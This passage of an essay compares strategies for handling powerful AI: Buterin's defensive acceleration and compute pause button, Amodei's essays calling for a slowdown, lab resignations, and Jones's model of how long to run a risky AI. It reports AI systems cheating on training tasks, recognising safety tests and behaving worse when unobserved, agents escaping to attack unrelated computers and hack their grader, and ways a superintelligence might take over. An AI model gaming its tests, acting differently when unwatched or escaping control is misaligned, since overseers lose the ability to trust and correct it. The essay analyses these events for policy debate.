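Community Notes is a better fit. Volunteers write and rate the notes. The software estimates how much of each rating comes from the rater's political leanings matching the note's slant, and it publishes a note only if strong support remains after subtracting that part. A note that appeals to only one side is therefore not published, even if most raters like it.

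Biological defences can work even when each is imperfect. Suppose each person with a new virus would infect three others. If clean air halves that number to 1.5, and masks and staying at home cut it by another 40 per cent, it falls to 0.9. Each round of infections is then smaller than the last, and the outbreak dies out. Buterin imagines something like this in 2042. Air filters have already slowed the virus, so it can be stopped without mandates if about 60 per cent of people wear masks when a pocket tester detects it and stay at home when they test positive.

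### Plans that depend on a small trusted group

Ten days before Buterin published his essay, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. The company's structure gave a non-profit board the power to restrain the business if it became dangerous. The board refused to explain its decision in detail, most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. Buterin calls the structure an abject failure and complains more generally of "far too many plans to save the world" that involve giving a few people extreme and secret power and hoping they use it wisely.

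One such plan was for a multinational consortium that would be the only body allowed to build the most advanced AI. Buterin thinks that if the consortium succeeded, it would become something close to a world government. He polled his followers on whether they would rather let one organisation have advanced AI ten years before everyone else or delay it by ten years for everyone. He ran nine versions of the poll, with different platforms and different candidates for the monopoly. A majority chose delay in all nine, and by at least two to one in seven.

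These polls are weak evidence of public opinion, because people who follow the co-founder of a cryptocurrency are unusually likely to distrust central control. They do show that a total ban might be more acceptable to libertarians than a licensing scheme that leaves a few companies in charge. In 2023, Buterin asked whether it might be more popular to ban extremely advanced AI and require everything below the limit to be open source.

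He does not assume that competition will keep power spread out either. At one time more than 70 per cent of the Ethereum network relied on a single program, Prysm, so a fault in it could have disrupted the whole system. The share fell below 45 per cent only because the community campaigned for alternatives. He doubts that any campaign would restore the balance if one AI system could improve itself faster than its rivals.

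Buterin describes d/acc both as a more selective form of e/acc and as a rebranding of effective altruists' differential technological development, with more weight on democracy. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) credits him with combining ideas that people often think conflict. Unlike a campaign to stop AI development, d/acc also gives engineers worried about AI something to build.

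### Liability and a worldwide pause button

The criticism Buterin found most convincing came from people worried about AI safety. They argued that clean air and secure software might take decades to spread, while superintelligence could arrive within six years. Protective technologies would then come too late, even if accelerated, unless somebody also slowed AI development. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin accepted that his first essay had offered only vague appeals on this point, and set out two kinds of regulation he could support.

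He would start with legal liability, which would let people harmed by AI sue. He prefers to hold users liable because they decide what an AI system does. Doing so would also reward companies for making tools that stay under their users' control. Since many users could not pay for the damage from a disaster, he would also consider holding liable the companies that build AI or offer it as a service. His most unusual suggestion is to make the owners of equipment liable if an AI system takes it over and does catastrophic damage with it. This rule would give every owner of a computer network a reason to secure it, though a hospital whose equipment was taken over might object that it was a victim too.

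Liability works best for small and medium-sized harms. A company worth $10 billion can't lose more than that, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to prevent $10 trillion of damage than to prevent $10 billion. If everyone died, no one would be left to sue. Buterin also admits that courts mostly can't hold armies liable, though he considers armies the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence.

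If liability proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by about 90 to 99 per cent for one to two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of work in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacency. To make the cut possible, manufacturers would build a secure component into industrial AI hardware. The hardware would keep running only if three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, each provided a signature every week.

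The same signatures would unlock every machine, so the three bodies could not shut down everyone else's hardware while leaving a favoured army's running. Consumer laptops would need no signatures, so Buterin aims for less than 100 per cent. He prefers this to the plan of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who proposed that the United States race to a decisive lead and then force limits on China.

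If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, a 90 per cent cut would set it back a little over three years, and a 99 per cent cut between six and seven. AI itself would be set back less, because researchers would keep what they had learned about using chips efficiently. Buterin points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. He uses the example to criticise a Californian bill that covered only models costing over $100 million to train, but it also suggests that developers could still train capable models with the remaining 1 to 10 per cent of computing power.

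The pause button would also not affect hardware that companies had already installed without the component, and a government that made its own chips could leave it out. Inspectors would have to catch both. Because all three signatures are necessary, any one of the bodies could threaten to shut down the world's data centres. That is still a narrower power than the one Buterin fears, since none of them could use the scheme to run a powerful AI that others lacked.

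Buterin regards the scheme as a stopgap because he thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years what a supercomputer can do now. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) argues that a year or two of slowdown would not be nearly enough to make the risk very small, and that doing so would take many years and probably an international agreement. Buterin's pause would help most if defenders already had a list of work to finish during it.

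### What he thinks of slowing AI in 2026

Two reports of Buterin's view in November 2026 appear to contradict each other. Dobler (2026) wrote in *Vitalik Buterin warnt* on 3 November that Buterin considered a brake on AI hopeless. Six days later, Francis (2026) wrote in *Crypto Bubble Check* that Buterin backed slowing the race to build data centres.

Both can be right, because someone can want a slowdown and doubt that anyone will achieve it. Buterin took that position in his debate with Verdon in March. He also wrote in 2025 that slowdown strategies can work in some contexts, "but they cannot work forever". He has acknowledged the objection that companies could easily get round a moratorium on new data centres, and has said that a pause button would be more valuable.

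Buterin has therefore moved towards slowing AI since 2023, when he said he was very uneasy about arguments for slowing any technology. He still opposes trusting a single group. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* reports that he rejects a plan for safety-minded companies to take the lead and then push for a worldwide halt.

### Whether defence can keep up in cybersecurity

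Computer security is the best early test of d/acc, because AI already helps both attackers and defenders. Buterin was fairly hopeful about computer security in 2023, because most of the money in cryptocurrency wallets had gone unstolen for over a decade, even though anyone who could break into them could have taken hundreds of billions of dollars anonymously.

AI has since made it much easier to find flaws in software. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that researchers had recorded more than 100,000 flaws that year by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and finds that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent.

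Even at a steady 1.4 per cent, 100,000 flaws would mean about 1,400 that attackers use, compared with fewer than 700 the year before. But the total includes many flaws that defenders found first and that criminals might have discovered later. A rise in recorded flaws can therefore mean that software is getting safer, as long as somebody fixes the flaws.

Large companies can repair flaws in large numbers. Microsoft repaired over 1,400 in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Much of the world's software depends on smaller teams, often volunteers, who are further behind. Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) cites a critical review by VulnCheck,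 which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, a repair rate of about 4 per cent. The rate will probably rise as maintainers work through the reports, and some may have made repairs that the ledger doesn't yet show.

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) that greater investment by both sides can favour attackers at first and defenders later. For example, attackers and defenders might each independently find the same share of a program's 1,000 hidden flaws. Repairs matter because attackers can use only the flaws they have found that defenders have not repaired.

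| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable by attackers if defenders fix all they find | Usable by attackers if defenders fix 4% of what they find |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 100 |
| 50% | 250 | 490 |
| 90% | 90 | 868 |
| 99% | 10 | 951 |

If defenders fix every flaw they find, better tools for both sides hurt defenders until each side finds half the flaws, and help them after that. If defenders fix only 4 per cent of the flaws they find, better tools keep making things worse. Real attackers and defenders don't search independently, and defenders do better than these results if they get the best tools first. But the comparison suggests that AI for repairing software and getting people to install the repairs deserves at least as much effort as AI for finding flaws.

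In October, word of two critical flaws in the programming language PHP, which runs an estimated 70 per cent of websites, leaked before repairs were ready. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that researchers using OpenAI's and Google's models found the flaws, and that PHP's developers released repairs on 21 October. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) recounts that many people feared attackers with AI would move faster than website owners, and that organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

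The episode is modest evidence in favour of defence. Friendly researchers found the flaws, and after five days the feared wave of attacks had not come. But the defenders relied on keeping a secret and failed, and a repair protects only the websites whose owners install it. Attackers need only one website that hasn't been updated, and they can study the repair to learn where the flaw was.

### Software that people can prove safe

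Defenders could avoid this race by writing software without the flaws. In formal verification, programmers state in precise logic what a program must always or never do, then prove that it meets those requirements for every possible input. A computer checks each step of the proof. Ordinary testing can try only some inputs, and attackers look for the ones that nobody tried.

There is good evidence that mathematically verifying software reduces errors. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Xuejun Yang and colleagues (2011) tested compilers, which translate programmers' code into machine instructions. They ran randomly generated programs through each compiler, looked for wrong results, and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. One compiler, CompCert, had a mathematically verified core, and the errors they found in it were in unverified parts.

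Cost has limited the use of formal verification. Researchers spent roughly 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, with under 10,000 lines of code. AI systems have become good at writing machine-checked proofs, which could make verification affordable for much more software. Buterin listed verification in 2025 among the technologies that protect both cryptocurrency and everyone else. The Block's *'It's really not just a blockchain anymore'* (2026) reports that it is central to his plans for Ethereum up to 2030.

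Verification also favours defenders more clearly than a tool that searches for flaws does, since an attacker gains almost nothing from a proof that a flaw isn't there. But a proof covers only the rules somebody thought to write down, and it won't stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller. Most existing software has no such proof and will be in use for years.

### Tools that serve both sides

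Critics of d/acc object that many technologies help attackers as well as defenders. A model that helps a hospital find security flaws in its software can also help a gang that wants to hold the hospital to ransom. Research on how viruses spread can help people design a vaccine or a weapon. Even a purely defensive technology can encourage attack, since a group planning to release a virus would face much less risk if its own members were vaccinated.

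Buterin answers that people also argue about what counts as freedom or equality without giving up on either. He admits that some technologies are hard to classify and that their classification can change over time. Many others are easy to classify, such as school ventilation, which has little known military use.

The reply is convincing for ventilation but less so for AI, the technology that matters most here and the hardest to classify. Who gets a tool first can matter more than what kind of tool it is. A model that would help attackers if everyone got it on the same day may help defence on balance if the people who maintain important software get it several months earlier. But somebody has to decide who gets it early, which brings back some of the central control that Buterin wants to avoid.

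### Who pays for protection

Markets tend to underfund defence because much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. A restaurant owner who installs air filters bears the whole cost, but the filters also protect the people whom customers would have gone on to infect. Many d/acc projects are close to what economists call public goods, which one person can use without leaving less for others and which can't easily be withheld from people who don't pay. This is especially true when developers give their designs away.

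The funding of Buterin's own examples illustrates the problem. He supports Balvi, an organisation that pays for open-source work on vaccines, air quality and pandemic detection. Its money came from what he calls an accidental windfall of Shiba Inu coins, a cryptocurrency. Work to protect people from pandemics should have a steadier source of income.

One of his remedies is quadratic funding, which uses a central pot to top up small donations. Under the basic formula, a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100, so the project is due $10,000. If one person gives $100, it is due only $100. Organisers scale the payments down to fit the pot. This directs more money to projects that many people value, without an official having to pick them.

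Buterin accepts that quadratic funding can become a popularity contest, in which well-known apps win and the obscure code they depend on gets nothing. In his later scheme, deep funding, jurors answer narrower questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, because people are bad at answering broader ones. In one study, people offered about $80 to save birds, whether there were 2,000 of them or 200,000. AI models estimate the answers to the comparisons that jurors have no time to make, and the organisers give most weight to the models whose estimates best match the jurors' answers.

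These methods can decide how to divide money, but somebody still has to provide it. Governments are the obvious source, but Kapoor and Narayanan complain that they have been reluctant to pay for resilience. Private investors can provide some of the money where customers will buy the protection, as with security software. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that interviewed Buterin on its podcast, pointed listeners to a programme for founders of defensive start-ups. Cleaner air in millions of public buildings will probably require taxes or regulation.

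### Whether any of this would stop a superintelligence

Buterin argues that defensive technologies such as air filters and secure wallets would help against a hostile superintelligence, though the connection is not obvious. Such a system might try to take over by hacking the world's computers, releasing a terrible plague, or persuading people to trust it or to distrust one another. Cyber, biological and info defence would make each of these harder.

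These defences would not cover everything. A superintelligence might find a method of attack that nobody has anticipated, or it might spend years gaining power peacefully by running companies and advising governments better than people can. By the time it acted against people, it might control the factories that make the filters. Proving software correct is the most promising of these defences, because a valid proof holds however clever the attacker is, but the attacker could still look for a weakness in the hardware or the staff.

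Defences are more useful against systems that are dangerous but not yet overwhelmingly powerful. They could make an early, clumsy takeover attempt fail, which would give people the second chance that Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect them to get. Even someone who expects superintelligence to defeat every defence eventually therefore has a reason to build them.

Buterin hopes that people will merge with AI in the long run. He thinks that without a world government to prevent it, somebody will eventually build a superintelligence that no human using ordinary tools could match. He would begin with AI that works alongside its user, such as image editors in which the artist and the machine take turns. Brain-computer interfaces would later cut the delay between a person's thought and the machine's response from seconds to milliseconds, and people might one day move their minds onto computers.

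His own argument about competition counts against this. If societies that leave people in charge lose to those that don't, a machine that has to wait for a human brain should also lose to one that doesn't. This has already happened in chess. For some years after computers overtook the world champion, a strong player with a computer could still beat a computer alone, but today's programs gain almost nothing from human advice. Brain implants also need surgery and years of medical trials, so AI developers would have to wait for them.

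Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, says that all the alternatives he has seen to letting AI take charge that involve building superintelligence are either worse or too unstable to last. The only better plan he knows of is not to build superintelligence. Buterin's defences would still be useful under that plan, since whoever enforced it would have to protect people from weaker AI and from anyone who broke the rules.

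## The frontier labs' position: build powerful AI, but carefully

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. All three have kept building more powerful AI. Amodei has given the longest explanation of why, in a series of essays that begins with AI's benefits. In September 2025 he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, which is compatible with what Danaher calls moderate optimism.

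### What Amodei hopes for

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei describes what could happen if everything goes right. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work on its own for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expects biology to advance as far in the five to ten years after its arrival as it otherwise would have in 50 to 100. His guesses include prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, a 95 per cent fall in cancer, cures for most mental illness and a human lifespan of about 150 years.

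For poor countries he describes a "dream scenario" of 20 per cent economic growth a year, half of it from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would raise sub-Saharan Africa's income per person to China's present level in five to ten years, but it would take the full ten. Starting from his figure of $2,000, income per person would reach only about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, and less if the population grew.

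These forecasts are radical, but Amodei rejects the idea that a superhuman AI would transform the world in days, because research needs more than intelligence. Cells grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Even very clever physicists may lack the data to choose between theories. Some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws, habits and clinical trials slow the use of new discoveries, and physics makes some things impossible. He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for instance by developing cell tests to replace animal experiments.

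Amodei's case for a tenfold speed-up in biology rests on a few major inventions, perhaps one a year, which he credits with more than half the field's progress. One is CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei thinks cleverer scientists would have seen this sooner. He may be right, but hindsight makes the discovery look easier than it was. Biologists in the 1980s knew of many other oddities in bacteria and couldn't tell which would prove useful without testing them. Those tests take laboratory time, one of the limits Amodei himself lists.

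He is much less hopeful about politics. AI could help governments with propaganda and surveillance as readily as it helps scientists with medicine, so he sees no strong reason to expect it to favour democracy. He proposed that an "entente" of democracies gain a lead in AI, partly by keeping advanced chips from adversaries, and then offer to share the benefits with countries that supported it.

### What he fears

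In January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, set out five kinds of danger from the same country of geniuses.

| Danger | What could happen | Defences he proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI systems act against people and perhaps take over | Better training, methods for looking inside models, monitoring, disclosure laws |
| Misuse for destruction | Someone with no expertise makes a biological weapon | Filters on models, screening of DNA orders, faster vaccines |
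| Seizure of power | A government or company uses drone armies, surveillance or propaganda to take control | Chip export controls, legal limits on governments, scrutiny of AI companies |
| Economic disruption | AI displaces half of entry-level office jobs in one to five years, and wealth concentrates | Better data on jobs, progressive taxes, philanthropy |
| Indirect effects | Rapid change brings problems that nobody foresaw, such as addiction to AI | AI that serves its users' long-term interests |

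Amodei takes misalignment seriously but rejects Yudkowsky and Soares's view that disaster is the default. He thinks such arguments assume an AI system that pursues only one goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from their training text. He worries that one of those characters could be destructive. In one experiment, Anthropic told its model Claude not to cheat on training tasks but gave it tasks on which it could. Claude cheated, then misbehaved in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. Anthropic solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, because this would expose flaws in the tasks.

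Both sides can cite this example. Changing the wording fixed the fault, which suggests that developers can correct misalignment as they find it. But the fault came from an instruction that looked harmless, and Amodei expects training to contain a great many such traps, some of which developers may notice too late. He also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests. When researchers altered a model so that it no longer believed anyone was testing it, it behaved worse, so good test results are weaker evidence of safety than they appear.

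### From "untenable" to "we must slow"

In the January essay, Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". If one company stopped, he argued, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He thought democracies could achieve only a "slight moderation" of the pace, by keeping chips from China for a few years and using some of the resulting lead to build more carefully. He also wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their safety tests, and stricter rules if the evidence of danger grew.

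By June, Amodei had decided that such modest requests were not enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the living tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to slow down, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the escape of OpenAI's agents, which had attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

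Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones they had. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers would have something to study during a slowdown. The argument is reasonable for alignment research, but it leaves out other uses of a pause, such as writing laws and securing computers, which people could have started on in 2023.

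Amodei's plan began with a promise that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with their governments' help. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law along these lines. It would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block a dangerous model even if a company used it only internally. Companies would also have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.

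Amodei continues to support building powerful AI. In November he still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", wanted export controls and thought that careful people could make the risks very small. But he has changed his mind about how far companies in democracies can slow down together and how much power governments should have over them. He has also become more willing to try negotiating with China than he was in January, when he was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, with a possible exception for biological weapons.

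Amodei's figures for the time available are hard to reconcile. He thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger. But in a passage of the November essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he puts American companies' lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months. Unless export controls widen that gap or China slows down too, the United States cannot take two extra years without losing the lead he thinks it must keep. Lifland would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China raced ahead regardless, he would resume research as slowly as he could without losing to it.

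### Whether the argument holds

Amodei justifies building powerful AI by arguing that it is coming whatever any one company does, that a careful company at the front can make it safer for everyone, and that the benefits are too great to give up. His argument also assumes that people can build powerful AI safely, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The claim that powerful AI is coming anyway is well supported if only one company stops building it. The leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, so if Anthropic closed tomorrow, others would soon replace it. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reports Anthropic's view that a pause by one lab would only "change who the front-runner is". But the claim may be false if all the developers stop. If each keeps building because the others would, their shared belief that powerful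 AI is inevitable helps to make it so. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei on the day his September essay appeared, which is some evidence that the main American developers could slow down together.

China is the harder case. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he finds the claim that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too. Part of Amodei's answer is that the leader could use its AI to build better AI, so a small lead might grow quickly.

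The best test of Amodei's premise that powerful AI is coming anyway would be to see how Chinese developers progressed while American ones slowed down. He would be right if they kept up their pace with their own methods and chips, but if they had been learning largely from American models, they would slow down too.

Amodei calls his plan for influencing competitors a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. The public record offers some support. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

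Competitors would provide better evidence if they kept up safety practices that cost them money. The filters that stop Claude from helping to make biological weapons account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some models. Amodei reports that some companies have installed similar filters and others have not, and he fears that companies will remove them to save money. If they did, his example would have had little lasting effect without a law requiring the filters.

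He admits that although a company has the most influence when it leads, its lead also makes everyone else go faster. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws its competitors into both races at once, towards superintelligence and towards a standard of safety that he considers woefully inadequate. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can also influence others from second place.

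The industry's history gives further reason for doubt. OpenAI's founders did not trust Google with the technology, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI, partly over safety. In both cases, people who wanted a more careful developer created another competitor. Nobody can test whether the world would be safer if Anthropic had never been founded.

Even if the benefits of AI are very large, that does not settle whether to build powerful AI now. A society that waits delays the benefits, and loses them only if it never resumes development. Narrower systems may also provide some of them. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won its creators a Nobel Prize and could not seize power. But Amodei expects the largest gains to come from AI that does everything a biologist does, including designing and running experiments. His case would be weaker if narrow tools kept producing major medical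 advances, and stronger if those advances came only after general systems took over the research.

The assumption that people can build powerful AI safely matters most, because the rest of the argument fails without it. Amodei argues that developers' choices affect the odds of disaster, so building AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. He is right, but developers can influence a risk without being able to make it small. His confidence would be better founded if researchers could predict and prevent a new model's misbehavior, and if their methods kept working as models grew stronger. More escapes like the one at OpenAI would count against it, especially if they happened after developers thought they had fixed the cause.

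### Altman's version of the argument

Sam Altman also wants to build powerful AI and fears it, but he has been more confident in releasing it early. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), he wrote that OpenAI would operate as if the risks were existential. He wanted to release gradually more powerful systems to the public, so that institutions could adapt and OpenAI could learn from its mistakes while the stakes were low. This resembles the trial and error that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and it faces the same objection, that a system may behave well only while people can still correct it.

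Altman also argued that it would be safer to reach artificial general intelligence soon, as long as progress after that was slow. If researchers reached it later, the world would have more chips, and developers could use a breakthrough on all of them at once. He has since helped to increase the supply of chips, which by his own reasoning makes a sudden jump in AI capabilities more likely. In January 2025 he joined President Trump to announce Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres.

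Amodei wants a law to stop AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement. In October 2025 Altman set OpenAI the goal of creating a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, though he said the company might fail. Such a researcher could still work under human supervision, but it would bring what Amodei wants to forbid much closer. Altman's support for Amodei in September was still partly consistent with his earlier views, since he had written in 2023 that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to train new models.

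### What the companies and their staff have done

Many employees wanted a slower pace before their chief executives called for one. In July 2026, 1,324 people who worked at AI labs signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei took up the phrase two months later. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that his September essay came days after an Anthropic employee quit over safety.

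The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) describes the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, who warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, though he judged current models to be low-risk. People at the same company can therefore disagree about whether to stay even when they all consider the danger serious.

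By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. According to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026), he called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs.

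The obvious objection to Bengio is that the labs would lose the employees most likely to speak up about danger. But Amodei's account of the race to the top gives Bengio some support. If companies change their practices when a candidate turns them down and says why, they should also notice when respected employees leave and say why. Departures would do more good if the people leaving were hard to replace than if the companies could quickly hire others who worried less.

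*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, late November 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and both companies had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Its point about internal models fits the events of the summer, when OpenAI's agents did their damage without any public release.

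Six days later Amodei announced in his November essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. No incident had prompted the delay, which would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and give the company time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new model that advanced the frontier to research better ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the company's shares had begun trading less than two weeks before. Investors usually dislike delays, so the timing is some evidence that Amodei means what he says, though a reputation for caution may also be good for business.

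Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, an estimate they think is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The 14-day wait would do more if the company kept to it while AI was taking over AI research. It would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. If every company had to wait 60 to 90 days, the first would be postponed by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

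Two or three days is very little time for the rest of the world to prepare. But the main purpose of the delay was to make Anthropic's own model safer, and the estimate does not measure whether it will. Anyone who stole the model's weights could remove its safeguards, so six weeks of security work might be well worthwhile.

A company can decide alone to delay its own model, but a joint slowdown raises an antitrust problem. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety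 work did not need to wait for one.

American law allows competitors to behave alike if they haven't agreed to do so, and several executives praising the same essay is weak evidence of an agreement. But a deal to improve products more slowly is the kind of thing antitrust law exists to prevent, because customers would get worse products for their money. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose another way to organise safety talks. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss.

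In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and was preparing to sell shares while describing a potential market of $30 trillion. If every company slowed down equally, Anthropic would probably keep its lead. Amodei's proposed law would partly answer this objection, because outside evaluators would check Anthropic's safety practices and the government could block its models too.

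## What speed is worth when survival is at stake

Andreessen says that delaying AI will cause deaths, and Amodei says that an extra year or two could make it much safer. Both may be right, in which case whether to wait depends on how many deaths a delay would cause and how much risk it would remove. Economists and philosophers have built models to compare the two. The models show which beliefs, apart from those about AI's danger, lead a person to favour speed, but they can't measure the danger itself.

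### How long to run a dangerous machine

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) imagines a society that can run a powerful AI for as many years as it likes and then switch it off. If it runs the AI for T years, consumption per person grows at a yearly rate g from c₀ to c₀ × e^(gT), where e is about 2.718. Each year there is also a chance δ that everyone dies, so the chance of surviving T years is e^(−δT). The survivors keep their higher consumption forever and face no more danger.

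Let u(c) be the utility, or well-being, that a person gets from consuming c in a year, with death counting as zero. The society wants to make its expected utility, e^(−δT) × u(c), as large as possible. One more year of AI raises consumption by g × c. If u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption, the rise is worth g × c × u′(c). But the extra year also brings a chance δ of losing everything, which is an expected loss of δ × u(c). The society should stop when the gain has shrunk to equal the loss:

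δ × u(c) = g × c × u′(c)

Dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) gives the stopping rule:

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

The left side, which Jones writes as v(c), is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Americans typically value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 each a year, so v is now about 6.

Jones tries a growth rate of 10 per cent and a yearly risk of 1 per cent. This makes the right side 10, so the society should keep going until v has risen from 6 to 10. v rises because richer people have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. How fast it rises depends on γ (gamma), a measure of risk aversion. If a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them when γ is 1, and a quarter as much when γ is 2.

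When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic. With today's consumption set to 1, both u(c) and v(c) equal 6 + ln c, so v reaches 10 when consumption has risen about 55-fold (e⁴). That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 33 per cent (1 − e^(−0.4)). When γ is 2, u(c) is 7 − 1/c and v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57 per cent. The society then runs the AI for only 4.5 years and accepts a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

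Small changes in the yearly risk can overturn these answers. If the risk is 2 per cent, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so the society should never switch the AI on, even with logarithmic utility. The answer changes at a risk of about 1.7 per cent. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up", and experts' estimates differ by far more than the gap between 1 and 2 per cent. Even when the 33 per cent gamble is worth taking, it raises expected utility only from 6 to 6.7 (0.67 × 10), a gain of about 12 per cent for a one-in-three chance of extinction.

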